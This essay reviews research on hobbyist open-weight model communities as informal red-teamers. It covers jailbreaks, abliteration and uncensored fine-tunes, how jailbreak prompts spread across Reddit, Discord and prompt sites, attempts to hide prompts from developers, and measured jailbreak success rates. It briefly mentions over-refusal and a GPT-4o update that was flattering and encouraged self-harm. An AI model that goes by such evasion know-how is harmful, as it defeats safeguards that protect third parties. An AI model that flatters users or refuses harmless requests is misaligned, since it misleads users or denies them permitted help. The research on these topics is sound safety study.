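# Hobbyist local-model communities as informal red-teamers of open-weight AI models

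## Who the hobbyists are and what useful scrutiny requires

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Since early 2023, a large amateur community has formed around running open-weight language models at home, where the company that trained a model cannot see what people do with it. Hobbyists compare models, compress them, train them further, have them play characters and try to get past their restrictions. Some of this resembles red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a system fail to reveal its weaknesses. But hobbyists mostly do it for their own reasons, after the model's release, and it isn't obvious that what they learn makes any model safer.

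### Weights, refusals and copies

A model's weights are billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that represent what the model has learned (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The developer of a closed model such as Claude keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users reach the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model gives users the weights themselves. An open-weight model that someone runs on their own machine is called a local model. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device. Most of the capable open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, are now Chinese, according to Hedlin (2026), who also describes these hardware differences in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

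After the main training run, developers usually put a model through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Safety training also produces over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a stuck process on a computer.

Users can get around a model's refusals in two ways. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. It doesn't change the weights, so the model still refuses the same request when someone makes it without the jailbreak. An uncensored model is a copy whose weights someone has changed so that it seldom refuses. Some people make these copies by training the model further, while others use abliteration, a family of weight edits that suppress refusal without retraining.

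A developer can also learn more from a new jailbreak than from an uncensored copy. A jailbreak can work on both closed and open models, and a new one may expose an unnoticed gap in the safety training. An uncensored copy shows that somebody with the weights could remove the safety training, which developers already know. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, hold that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and they count thousands of text models that people have tuned for this purpose.

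A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further on new data, and a quantized copy is a version compressed to fit on consumer hardware. Compression did a lot to make the hobby possible. On 11 March 2023, Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, reported running Meta's language model LLaMA on his laptop, with the seven-billion-parameter version compressed to a 4-gigabyte file. People publish and download all these variants on model hubs, above all Hugging Face. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), puts the number of open models there at about two million.

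### The people

The best-known meeting place is r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after Meta's model that now covers any open-weight model that runs locally. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected its posts from 10 March 2023 onwards, more than 52,000 in all, and describe a mix of casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry. In the threads they sampled, at least half of the commenters left a single comment, while a small core wrote much of the discussion. If posting is a fair sign of who examines a model, considerably fewer people do so than the forum's membership suggests.

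Fine-tuners and makers of quantized copies work on the model files themselves, and they depend on each other. In one case from the forum, a member published a fine-tune and a new training method but lacked the computing power for larger versions. Other members donated theirs, trained the model at three sizes and shared the results in several compressed formats. Lee and colleagues also found that quantized copies often came without a standard quality test, so users could not tell how much a copy differed from the original. This complicates bug reports, because odd behaviour in a compressed copy may come from the compression rather than from anything the developer did.

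Independent jailbreakers, who don't work for the developer, need none of this equipment. They write prompts that defeat refusals, and they can target a closed model as easily as a local one. Roleplay users also work through text, but they have a model play a character, often from a character card (a text file that describes a fictional person). They care about the persona, meaning who the model presents itself as and how steadily it keeps that up over a long conversation.

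The groups overlap a great deal. Roleplay users are among the audience for uncensored fine-tunes, a fine-tuner may well test a new model with jailbreaks, and one person can belong to every group. But they notice different problems. For example, someone who compresses models will notice lost accuracy, and someone far into a long story will notice when its villain becomes polite.

### The many-eyes claim

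The argument for counting such people as a safety resource comes from open-source software, whose developers publish the human-readable code. Its best-known version is Linus's Law, which the programmer Eric Raymond stated in *Release Early, Release Often*, an essay on how Linus Torvalds ran the Linux project: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond reasoned that each added user strains a program in a slightly different way, so a bug that baffles its developer will look simple to someone whose tools and habits happen to match it. Torvalds corrected him, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

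*Increased security through open source* (2008) applies Raymond's argument about bugs in general to security: different users find different holes, so openness brings more patches sooner. On the evidence it cites, patches come almost twice as fast as for closed software. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, extended the argument to AI in a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they claimed that open models let people discover and fix vulnerabilities. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the narrower claim that open weights lower the cost of independent security research, because outsiders can probe failures, build defensive tools and repeat each other's tests. This claim is easier to defend, but lower costs don't guarantee that anyone will do the research.

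Security specialists have doubted Linus's Law for decades. Put in order, their doubts amount to four conditions that scrutiny must meet before it protects anyone:

- someone looks at the right thing;
- that person recognises a flaw;
- someone tells a party able to act;
- the fix reaches users.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in 1999 that publishing code does not make people examine it. His *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020) supports this with figures from GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects. Vulnerabilities there could go undetected for more than four years on average, though once found they were usually fixed in just over a month. Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security* suggests this is because people read the part of the code they want to change, which is often small, and aren't thinking about security. The same is probably true of hobbyists. A person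 who wants a horror story finds out within minutes whether a model will write one, and has no particular reason to check whether it also writes insecure software.

Recognising a flaw takes both attention and skill. Theo de Raadt, whose OpenBSD team built its reputation on auditing code, rejected the many-eyes argument in eWeek's *Does Openness Help or Hurt?*, arguing that most of the people looking aren't qualified. *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), a Columbia University blog post, says that secure programming is a separate skill most programmers never learned, and that good review needs automated analysis as well as human readers.

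Recognition is harder still with language models, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that there is no clear link between a model's weights and its behaviour. Hobbyists mostly have to judge a model by what it writes. They can easily see when it fails to refuse a request, but it takes a chemist to tell whether a fluent answer about chemistry is dangerous or merely wrong.

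The software industry took decades to settle its customs for reporting flaws, which Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and waits to publish so that there is time for a repair. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, and attackers may exploit the flaw before it is repaired. Many companies now pay "bug bounties" for reports, whereas earlier they often responded with legal threats. AI is at an earlier stage. Hall and colleagues note that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage this kind of research, and that some researchers have been pressured to redact their findings.

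Hobbyists who find a problem in a local model also have to work out whom to tell. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models as products of many rounds of modification and redistribution, often across several countries. A hobbyist who notices something alarming in a compressed copy of a fine-tuned model could write to the original developer, the fine-tuner, whoever compressed it or the hub that hosts it, and each might reasonably think another is responsible.

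### Why a fix seldom reaches a downloaded model

Even when a report reaches the right person, a flaw in an open-weight model is hard to fix. A software vendor would typically change a few lines of code and push the new version out through an app store or an automatic updater. Zingg and colleagues find that neither step works for model weights. Quick repairs, such as a little extra training against the flaw, are unreliable and sometimes only make the flaw harder to detect. The only sure remedy, in their view, is retraining from scratch, which costs far too much to do after every report. There is also no established channel for delivering the new version. People run local models offline, may never hear of an update, and have often modified their copy so that the new version would not fit it or would break their set-up. A developer can release a filter alongside the model to catch harmful requests,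 but the user can switch it off.

Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found the model excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

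Incentives make this worse. A person who installs a software patch protects themselves, so each installation leaves attackers with one fewer target. A jailbreak, as Zingg and colleagues explain, usually endangers a third party who never touches the model. A user who wants harmful answers has every reason to keep the old version, and upgrades by harmless users do nothing to stop that user.

Krikorian objects that the power to revoke access was never worth much, because it affects only a lab's own customers and many capable open models are beyond any one government's reach. He is right that withdrawing one model leaves others available, but the power still matters when a particular model has a flaw. OpenAI could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update for everyone it served, whereas the maker of a downloaded model cannot recall the copies people already have.

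Findings about a released open-weight model mostly help improve the next one. A developer who learns of a weakness can choose different training data for the successor, or test it harder before release on the assumption that people will tamper with it. These changes may reach more users than expected. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research on Hugging Face which found that users move to each new model as it outperforms the last, although the old copies stay available to anyone who prefers them. Findings can also help developers of unrelated models, because attacks developed on open weights sometimes work on those models too, including closed ones that their owners can still change.

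### Where a finding can go

Suppose a forum member finds a prompt that a new model reliably fails to refuse. The member may disclose it to the developer or another responsible party so that they can act on it. Researchers may collect it from public forums, perhaps long afterwards, to study it or to build tests and defences. Other users may copy it, adapt it and try it on other models. Someone who sees the refusals as the real defect may also use the finding to help remove the model's safeguards and publish an altered copy without them.

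One finding can end up in several of these places, and a public post is hard to classify. In software terms, it is full disclosure if the developer reads it. Some developers may, since Lee and colleagues report that industry leaders trust r/LocalLLaMA as a source for evaluating new releases. A forum thread is therefore weak evidence either way about whether a developer heard of a flaw. A reply, a changed model or a credited report would be stronger evidence that they did.

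The evidence on hobbyists has to be judged against both lists, the conditions that a piece of scrutiny met and the destinations that its findings reached, because success on one can look like failure on the other. Over-refusal is a difficult example. A user notices that a model declines harmless questions, correctly calls this a flaw and complains on the forum, and within days another member uploads a copy that no longer refuses. The user looked, recognised a real defect and told someone able to act, and the fix reached everyone who wanted it, but it also removed the refusals that the developer had good reason to include.

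## What interviews and forum threads say about motives

What hobbyists examine in a model depends largely on what they want from it, so their motives affect whether their scrutiny is useful. Researchers have studied these motives by reading forum threads, sorting questions left on model pages, interviewing people who attack language models and surveying ordinary chatbot users. Most of the people they studied want a model that works, keeps their data private and does as they ask, and many simply enjoy seeing what it will do. Some also worry about harm to others, but this concern comes up mainly among people who set out to attack models, and much less among those who run them at home.

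### Reasons for running a model at home

The largest body of evidence is Lee and colleagues' archive of r/LocalLLaMA, which contains posts and 731,615 comments up to the end of January 2025. They used software to group the posts by similarity into 56 topics, chose 23 that were relevant to their questions about openness, adoption and problem-solving, and selected the posts with the most comments. One researcher then read the selected threads and labelled passages by theme, discussing the labels with the rest of the team.

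It isn't clear how much that researcher read. Lee and colleagues give the sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another, while their topic-by-topic figures add up to 132 posts. The difference in posts hardly matters, but if the lower comment count is right, the close reading covered less than a sixth of the discussion under those posts.

The selection also favours popular threads. The least-discussed thread in the sample had nine comments, and the average was 119. A member's careful account of a strange failure would have been left out if it got only two replies.

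Control comes up often in the selected threads. Members complained that companies change hosted models without warning. One said that unannounced updates had broken their workflows, and another got very different answers to the same prompt. A model file on a user's own disk doesn't change unless the user changes it. Members also wanted to keep private material away from companies, and one who used language models in therapy needed to run them locally to protect patients.

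Members also experiment because they enjoy it, and once someone owns the machine, another test costs only electricity. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) cost $20 at home, against $400 through the cheapest paid service. A software developer in the sample expected AI to threaten jobs like theirs and wanted to learn how the models worked while the technology was still new.

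The coder marked tinkering as a theme 284 times, cost 144 times and privacy 129 times, but censorship only 34 times. These counts suggest that people don't gather on the forum mainly to strip safeguards from models. But the sampling probably understated the interest in unrestricted models. For example, the software found 363 posts about story-writing models, and only one of them was in the sample.

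*AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what personal data people share with chatbots, offers some support for the privacy motive. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the answers of 277 of the survey's 422 participants, reports that people who ran a local model shared most kinds of personal data with chatbots more often than the others did. That is what you would expect if they trusted their own machines more. Hobbyists therefore probably see some failures that they will never post, because someone who has confided in a local model about their health or marriage has good reason to keep the conversation private, even if the model gives dangerous advice.

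### Dislike of filters and low perceived risk

Members in the sample called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a model limited for safety to a dull knife. They preferred to set their own standards. Lee and colleagues say this preference drives the popularity of uncensored fine-tunes, which people use for horror fiction, erotic roleplay and other purposes. In 26 of the 34 passages on censorship, members argue that models shouldn't be censored at all. In the other eight, they say an uncensored model gives a truer picture of how people think.

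A developer could act on some of these complaints, such as the complaint that a model won't describe a wound in a horror story. But most of the coded passages seem to be general objections, such as that models shouldn't have filters, which give the developer nothing specific to fix. Requests to developers can be just as general. When members discussed what they wanted from a future version of Google's Gemma model, they asked for looser content filters and better multilingual support.

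Lee and colleagues also found that members saw little risk in letting anyone fine-tune a model freely. Members reasoned that there will always be bad actors, with or without language models, and one asked whether not having a language model stops anybody from running a scam. That question doesn't address the main concern of people who worry about open weights, which is that a model will make an existing scammer faster or more convincing.

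In the same threads, members made a better argument about how models are distributed. They expected that if regulators pushed models off trusted sites such as Hugging Face, people would get them through less secure channels, where it is harder to know what a file contains.

The coding is less one-sided than this account suggests. The coder marked 14 passages as seeing high risk and 14 as seeing low risk. The whole theme has only 20 passages, so some presumably count as both. These counts don't show that half of the members who raised the subject feared misuse of open weights. The one high-risk passage that Lee and colleagues quote is about companies that sell "long-term relationships" with AI companions. The member found this isolating and suspected the companies of harvesting data. Someone could have that worry and still want every model to be free of restrictions.

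Members had much more to say about regulation, which the coder marked 85 times. Critics on the forum regarded "safety" as a pretext that large companies use to shut out competitors. They also objected to proposals such as the "kill switch" requirement in SB 1047, a California bill they believed developers of open models could not have complied with. Someone who sees safety this way is unlikely to describe their own testing as safety work, even when it is, so a study that searches for the word "safety" is likely to miss such testing.

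The same people take security seriously when their own machines are at stake. The sample includes two threads warning that a model file in a common format could carry malicious code. Such a file would harm the person who downloads it, unlike a model that helps scam a stranger. Zingg and colleagues' point that people install patches to protect themselves seems to apply to which risks they attend to as well.

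### The flaws that members look for

Lee and colleagues describe much of the forum's work as a cycle. Someone shares something useful but unfinished, others say what is wrong with it, and eventually somebody builds what was missing. For instance, several members posted systems that let a model search a set of documents before answering, but gave no evidence that the answers were accurate. Commenters objected and discussed how to test such systems, which led one contributor to build a toolkit called AutoRAG, partly to standardise the testing. When updates to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, kept causing trouble for users, an experienced member started a separate version that put stability first.

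Members checked each other's claims about models. When someone posted impressive test scores, experienced users accused them of choosing favourable tasks or described cases where the model still failed. The poster usually ran new tests or released an improved version in response. When one member measured how much compression degraded a model, others repeated the measurements on their own copies and added their results.

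This is much like red-teaming, and it meets all four conditions for useful scrutiny. Members examine what they care about and know enough to recognise a fault. The person who can fix it is often in the thread, and users are waiting for the new version. So hobbyists can find flaws and get them fixed without anyone organising them. But the flaws in these examples all made something less useful to the members themselves.

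Lee and colleagues' coder applied the label for bug reports 24 times and the label for suggestions for future releases 87 times. The list of labels has none for red-teaming, safety testing or disclosure, and none of the topics Lee and colleagues list concerns any of these.

That is only weak evidence that members don't do such things. Lee and colleagues weren't studying safety testing, and they don't list the topics they passed over. About 44 per cent of posts fitted no topic, and they sampled just 12 of those posts. The coder also didn't need to separate dangerous bugs from merely annoying ones. It is fair to conclude that safety testing didn't stand out to someone reading some of the forum's busiest threads.

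Hugging Face is a better place to look for reports to developers, because each model there can have a public discussion page where users can report a flaw to the publisher within a minute. For *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,250 threads from the pages of 38 much-discussed models. They removed very short posts and threads containing only images, then drew a random sample of 662 threads, half about general text models and half about models that also handle images or sound. Two annotators labelled every thread and could give one thread several labels.

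The labels fall into seven categories: capability, ease of use, reliability, compatibility with other software, computing requirements, comparisons with other models, and general impressions. Ease of use accounts for 397 of the 781 labels. The most common single subject, with 85 labels, was permission to download a model, mostly from people waiting for Meta to approve their requests for Llama. Users also asked how to run and fine-tune models, and complained about faulty example code.

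Safety is not among the seven categories. The closest is a small group on bias and moderation within the reliability category, which received four labels. Two were about bias and two about content moderation, where the main complaint was that the restrictions were too strict. Ordinary bug reports received 14 labels, and plainly broken outputs, such as garbled text, received 22. Users also checked developers' performance claims, and about half of the 12 labels on benchmarks involved people who couldn't reproduce a published score.

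I give this more weight than the missing labels in the forum study, because Liu and colleagues sampled at random and built most of their categories from what users had written. But their selection criteria probably removed some relevant material. They dropped models whose discussions were mainly political or non-technical, and an argument about what a model should be willing to say could easily count as political. They also dropped models with fewer than 50 threads, which excludes most hobbyist fine-tunes, and none of the 21 text models they kept is an uncensored copy.

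A sample of this size can also miss rare events. If one thread in a thousand reported a serious safety flaw, there would be about an even chance of finding none among 662. A developer might learn more from one such thread than from all the others. The sample does show that people seldom use these pages to discuss dangerous behaviour, and that a developer who wanted such reports would have to pick them out from many requests for access and technical help.

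### People who set out to break models

Most people in these threads came to use a model, and any testing they did was incidental. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models on purpose. They started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. A peer-reviewed version came out in PLOS ONE in January 2025, but the interviews date from December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and before LLaMA made local models popular. They are best read as a record of how the hobby began, when most of its targets ran on company servers.

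The interviewees were not all hobbyists, either. They included researchers, software engineers and a penetration tester (someone organisations pay to break into their systems), and their employers included Microsoft and Google. Some worked on professional red teams. Others were students or artists, and one did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, but many knew a lot more about computing than a typical user.

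Inie and colleagues settled on the term "red-teaming" only after analysing their interviews. When they asked participants what they called the activity, the most common answer was "prompt engineering", and individual participants offered "alchemy" and "spellcasting". The researchers defined red-teaming by five features: people seek out a model's limits, mean no harm, work by hand rather than with automated attacks, build on one another's discoveries, and have what Inie and colleagues call an alchemist mindset. This mindset means that they mix things together to see what happens, without really knowing why any of it works.

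The study by Inie and colleagues doesn't show what share of jailbreakers are harmless. They set out to study people who share their methods openly, and they define red-teaming as non-malicious. Someone who found a jailbreak and quietly used it to commit fraud would fall outside that definition and would probably never have received an invitation. Inie and colleagues also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

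Curiosity and fun were the main motives among the 28 participants studied by Inie and colleagues. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one, and another described losing an hour or two to an experiment they hadn't really meant to start. The researchers say that most participants (more than 14) attacked models simply for fun and that many (between 7 and 13) were also motivated by concern about harm. They avoid exact counts because they wanted to map the range of motives, not measure it.

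Some participants had practical concerns. One wanted the public to see that a clever opponent could break these systems at once, so that people wouldn't trust a company's assurances that it had them under control. Another wanted software developers to know that certain attacks had no fix and that they therefore shouldn't build some applications. Several doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press attention, was the most important harm. Participants most often raised the dangers of misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on software that takes its instructions in ordinary language. Recognition and career prospects also motivated some participants. One had reached about 100,000 people with a joke that ChatGPT wrote, and another hoped that somebody would hire them to attack these systems for a living.

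Professionals and hobbyists also differ in what they count as success, which matters more to anyone who hopes to use the results. Inie and colleagues found that professionals look for "failure modes", while hobbyists often want the model to obey. Hobbyists with that goal are finished once they get the answer, but professionals still have to find out how often the attack works, whether small changes stop it and what else fails in the same way. Developers need much of that information to repair the flaw properly.

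Most hobbyist participants did not keep organised records of their prompts or the model's answers, although many thought they should. They typically spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and much of the community's knowledge was in screenshots scattered around the internet. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a screenshot shows that the model gave an answer once but is little evidence of how often it would do so again.

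Even so, people with other aims used this material. One professional red-teamer told Inie and colleagues that their team had an academic framework for attacking AI systems, but started over when it had to test language models and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. Inie and colleagues add that many of the techniques had stopped working by publication, partly because people had shared them so openly. A person who jailbreaks a model for fun can therefore unintentionally help make it safer. But these were mostly hosted models, whose owners could change them for everyone at once.

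Participants said much less about reporting discoveries directly to developers. Inie and colleagues included "responsible disclosure" among the 265 tags they used to label the interviews, but it isn't a theme in their findings. Participants usually posted discoveries where others could see them, and only one recalled any criticism for doing so.

### How common the motives are, and who is missing

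Interviews with prominent jailbreakers can't show how common their motives are among other users, but a survey by Grosse and Ebert (2025), *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, gives some indication. In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 adults in Britain and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 231 said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Asked why, with more than one answer allowed, 129 said they wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 said they did it for entertainment and 120 said they wanted a particular piece of information.

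That last reason is much less prominent in the interviews. People who become known for jailbreaks often care more about whether an attack works than about what the model tells them, whereas ordinary users are about as likely to want the answer as to want the fun. Two people wrote in other reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Both were probably dealing with over-refusal.

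Grosse and Ebert didn't list concern about safety as a possible reason, so their survey can't show how many people had that motive, though nobody wrote it in. Nearly all the participants used ChatGPT, so the results may not carry over to people who run their own models. Grosse and Ebert also counted even mild attempts to get round a refusal as jailbreaking, and they wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of this behaviour better.

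The r/LocalLLaMA archive includes 61,408 people who commented at least once but not those who only read the forum, and neither a bigger survey nor a longer interview would easily fill that gap. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male than the general population, and Lee and colleagues had almost no information about who the commenters were. To protect privacy, the researchers removed everything that members or moderators had deleted, which may have excluded some of the most dangerous posts.

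Forum threads show what members are willing to say in front of one another, and so which opinions are acceptable there. Disliking filters is clearly acceptable, and so is criticising someone's test scores. The threads show much less about what members do in private. A member who used a local model to plan a crime would have good reason not to post about it, and one who emailed the developer about a serious flaw might not post about it either.

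## How jailbreak prompts spread between forums

A jailbreak is text, so anyone can copy it from one site to another, and researchers can use dated copies to trace roughly where it went. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this for the first year after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers first posted the study in August 2023 and later extended the data to December.

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks, from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join by invitation), three prompt-sharing websites, and two existing datasets. They identified the jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels, such as a "Jailbreak" tag on a Reddit post. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

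Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 continued sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, moving on to newer models as they came out. Activity on r/LocalLLaMA was similarly uneven.

Shen and colleagues compared prompts by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into another. They linked prompts that were more than half alike and used a standard algorithm to find densely linked groups. This produced 131 "communities", which are clusters of similar texts, such as an original prompt and its variants, rather than groups of people. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The 11 largest lasted 208 days on average, and each appeared on about seven sources.

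### Routes between platforms

Most jailbreaks appeared first on Reddit or Discord. They usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after the first sighting elsewhere. The earliest large cluster of similar prompts, which had the model play a character who ignored its rules, appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. The cluster stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI had made changes that kept the prompts from working.

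The 23-day average seems to come from at most the 11 large clusters, so one slow cluster could change it a lot. A prompt may also have circulated on a server outside the study before anyone posted it on one of the 14 sources.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord accounted for at least 62 per cent of the jailbreaks in the collection each month. From September, websites accounted for more than 75 per cent, and two of the large clusters appeared only on FlowGPT, a site where users publish and rate prompts. Shen and colleagues think that people had started to combine a prompt with a model, offer them as a ready-made service and promote it on the forums. Prompts therefore spread from forums to websites mainly in the early months of the hobby.

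### Prompts that members kept to themselves

One cluster of jailbreak prompts spread much more slowly than the rest. It started on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the comments around these prompts and found members asking others not to post them on public platforms, to avoid detection. They suggest that the delay may have been deliberate, but don't say how many members made such requests.

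This is a problem for the many-eyes claim. Raymond's argument about software depends on users wanting the bugs they find to be fixed. A jailbreaker who wants to keep using a flaw is worse off once the developer fixes it. The people in these Discord discussions had recognised real flaws, but some tried to keep the developer from hearing about them. More people like this would uncover more flaws without making anyone safer.

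The secrecy probably protected the prompts less than members hoped. Most of the prompts targeted hosted chatbots, whose operators can examine what users type. OpenAI could have found these prompts in its own records without joining the server. The developer of a local model has no such records, so forum posts are more useful to it. People who jailbreak local models also have less reason to be secretive, because the developer can't change the copy on their disk.

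Shen and colleagues found the Discord servers through a public directory, so even these groups were fairly easy to join. The study would have missed any group that took more care to stay hidden.

### The platforms in 2025 and 2026

Discord was still a major source two years later. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searched Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and GitHub between January and May 2025 for 127 terms associated with attacks on language models. The system then used a language model to rate each match's relevance. Discarding unreadable files and near-duplicates left 198 prompts. Discord supplied 85 of them (42.9 per cent), Reddit 62, GitHub 36 and security forums 15.

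The study describes the Discord prompts as "first-seen" there, but it is a single snapshot and didn't trace any prompt from one platform to another. Its example of a jailbreak moving between sites is hypothetical. Discord's 42.9 per cent is therefore its share of the prompts the system collected, some of which could have started elsewhere.

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the three Reddit forums that Shen and colleagues had studied. The forum had about 13,500 accounts when they collected their data and more than 229,000 when it closed, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit's notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. At about the same time, X announced new terms that forbid prompts intended to override safety controls. Many of the displaced Reddit users went to Discord. Developers could search the old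 forum without asking anyone, but they have to find and join a Discord server before they can search it. The ban may therefore have made jailbreaks harder for developers to find without making them much rarer.

Companies that track online threats describe a similar spread across platforms. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, a researcher at one such company, Open Measures, says people discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, reports activity in direct messages as well as on forums and Telegram between July 2025 and July 2026, and found users moving from fixed prompts to other methods. Both accounts come from organisations whose business is finding threats, and they are mainly about people who want to abuse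 AI.

The most thorough recent study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), also covers criminals rather than hobbyists. It examined 97,895 threads from cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025. No AI topic it tracked, including jailbreaks, had more than 100 threads in a month. Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised jailbroken models for criminal use and many people asked for free access, but users rarely discussed whether these products were useful. Most forum users who adopted AI chose mainstream products, and Hughes and colleagues think the safeguards on those products helped limit harm. Their software couldn't assign every thread to a topic, so the monthly counts are probably too low. Still, there is little evidence on the forums that readily available jailbreaks have transformed cybercrime.

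### Why a popular prompt may seldom work

Gasmi and colleagues also tested the prompts they had collected. They gave each one a risk score out of 100, the average of its ratings for potential harm, sophistication and popularity. They then rewrote every prompt in 71 ways, for example by translating it, and tried the results on nine closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2 per cent of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.6 per cent for GPT-4.5 to 4.1 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Prompts from Discord succeeded slightly more often than the rest, at 2.8 per cent. Another table in the study gives success rates of 11 per cent for low-risk prompts and 17 per cent for moderate-risk ones, but the researchers don't explain why these are higher than the overall rate.

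Prompts can be useful even when the overall success rate is only 2 per cent. A prompt that worked in just one of its 71 versions would score 1.4 per cent on a given model, but a user needs only one working version. Gasmi and colleagues also found that 45 per cent of responses were neither clear refusals nor clearly harmful, and counted none of them as successes.

The researchers' risk scores were not much help in finding the prompts that worked best. Prompts that scored between 42 and 47 succeeded less often than those between 34 and 41, and the researchers redrew their risk categories after seeing this. They had committed to telling vendors about any prompt that scored 80 or more, but the highest score was 47.

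Shen and colleagues found much higher success rates in their main test. They combined 55 prompts from the 11 large clusters with 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 69 per cent of the questions on average with a jailbreak and 41 per cent without one. The 41 per cent figure is high partly because the questions included requests for legal advice and political campaign material, which the model usually answered anyway.

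The same prompts did almost as well on the June version, but on the November version the average fell to 10 per cent. Shen and colleagues noticed that this version refused even to add one and one when the question came with an old jailbreak. They suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. If so, circulating widely puts a prompt at a disadvantage, because developers can most easily block prompts they have already seen. The three prompts that still had compliance rates above 80 per cent all came from small clusters.

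Blocking a known prompt left the underlying weakness in place. For the best prompt in the large clusters, small changes in wording raised the compliance rate from 48 to 86 per cent. Public sharing may have helped OpenAI block particular prompts, but people could often get around the block by editing them.

Other updates may have reduced harmful answers more generally. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) found that replies in a collection of chatbot conversations became less toxic in June 2023, although users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. They attribute this to model updates. However, they identified jailbreaks by toxic language, so they would have counted a polite answer to a dangerous question as an ordinary conversation. This may be why they saw an improvement in June,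 when Shen and colleagues found hardly any.

Popularity is also a poor sign that anyone has tested a prompt properly. Shen and colleagues found that comments under a jailbreak were often about whether it worked. People may pass a prompt on because it is funny or worked once. When the researchers tested 129 prompts from the smaller clusters, the March version complied 64 per cent of the time on average, only slightly less often than with the popular prompts.

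Some jailbreaks made a model less willing to answer. Google's PaLM 2 answered 99 per cent of the political campaigning questions when Shen and colleagues asked them directly, but 72 per cent when they added a jailbreak. In a similar case, GPT-3.5 was playing a character with one narrow purpose and declined to write campaign emails because they were unrelated to it.

### How much of this applies to open-weight models

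Most of this evidence is about closed chatbots. Gasmi and colleagues searched r/LocalLLaMA for prompts, but all nine models they tested were closed, and they say their results don't extend to other models. In Shen and colleagues' collection, FlowGPT is the best guide to which models people were attacking, because it required uploaders to name a target model for each prompt. About 93 per cent of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which leaves at most about 7 per cent for open-weight models.

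Half of the models that Shen and colleagues tested did have open weights, though. Their results for questions about illegal activity, one of the 13 areas, allow a comparison with the closed models:

| Model | Weights | Compliance without a jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | With the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 5% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | closed | 1% | 54% | 100% |
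| PaLM 2 | closed | 13% | 49% | 85% |
| ChatGLM | open | 11% | 47% | 97% |
| Vicuna | open | 7% | 53% | 90% |
| Dolly | open | 77% | 77% | 89% |

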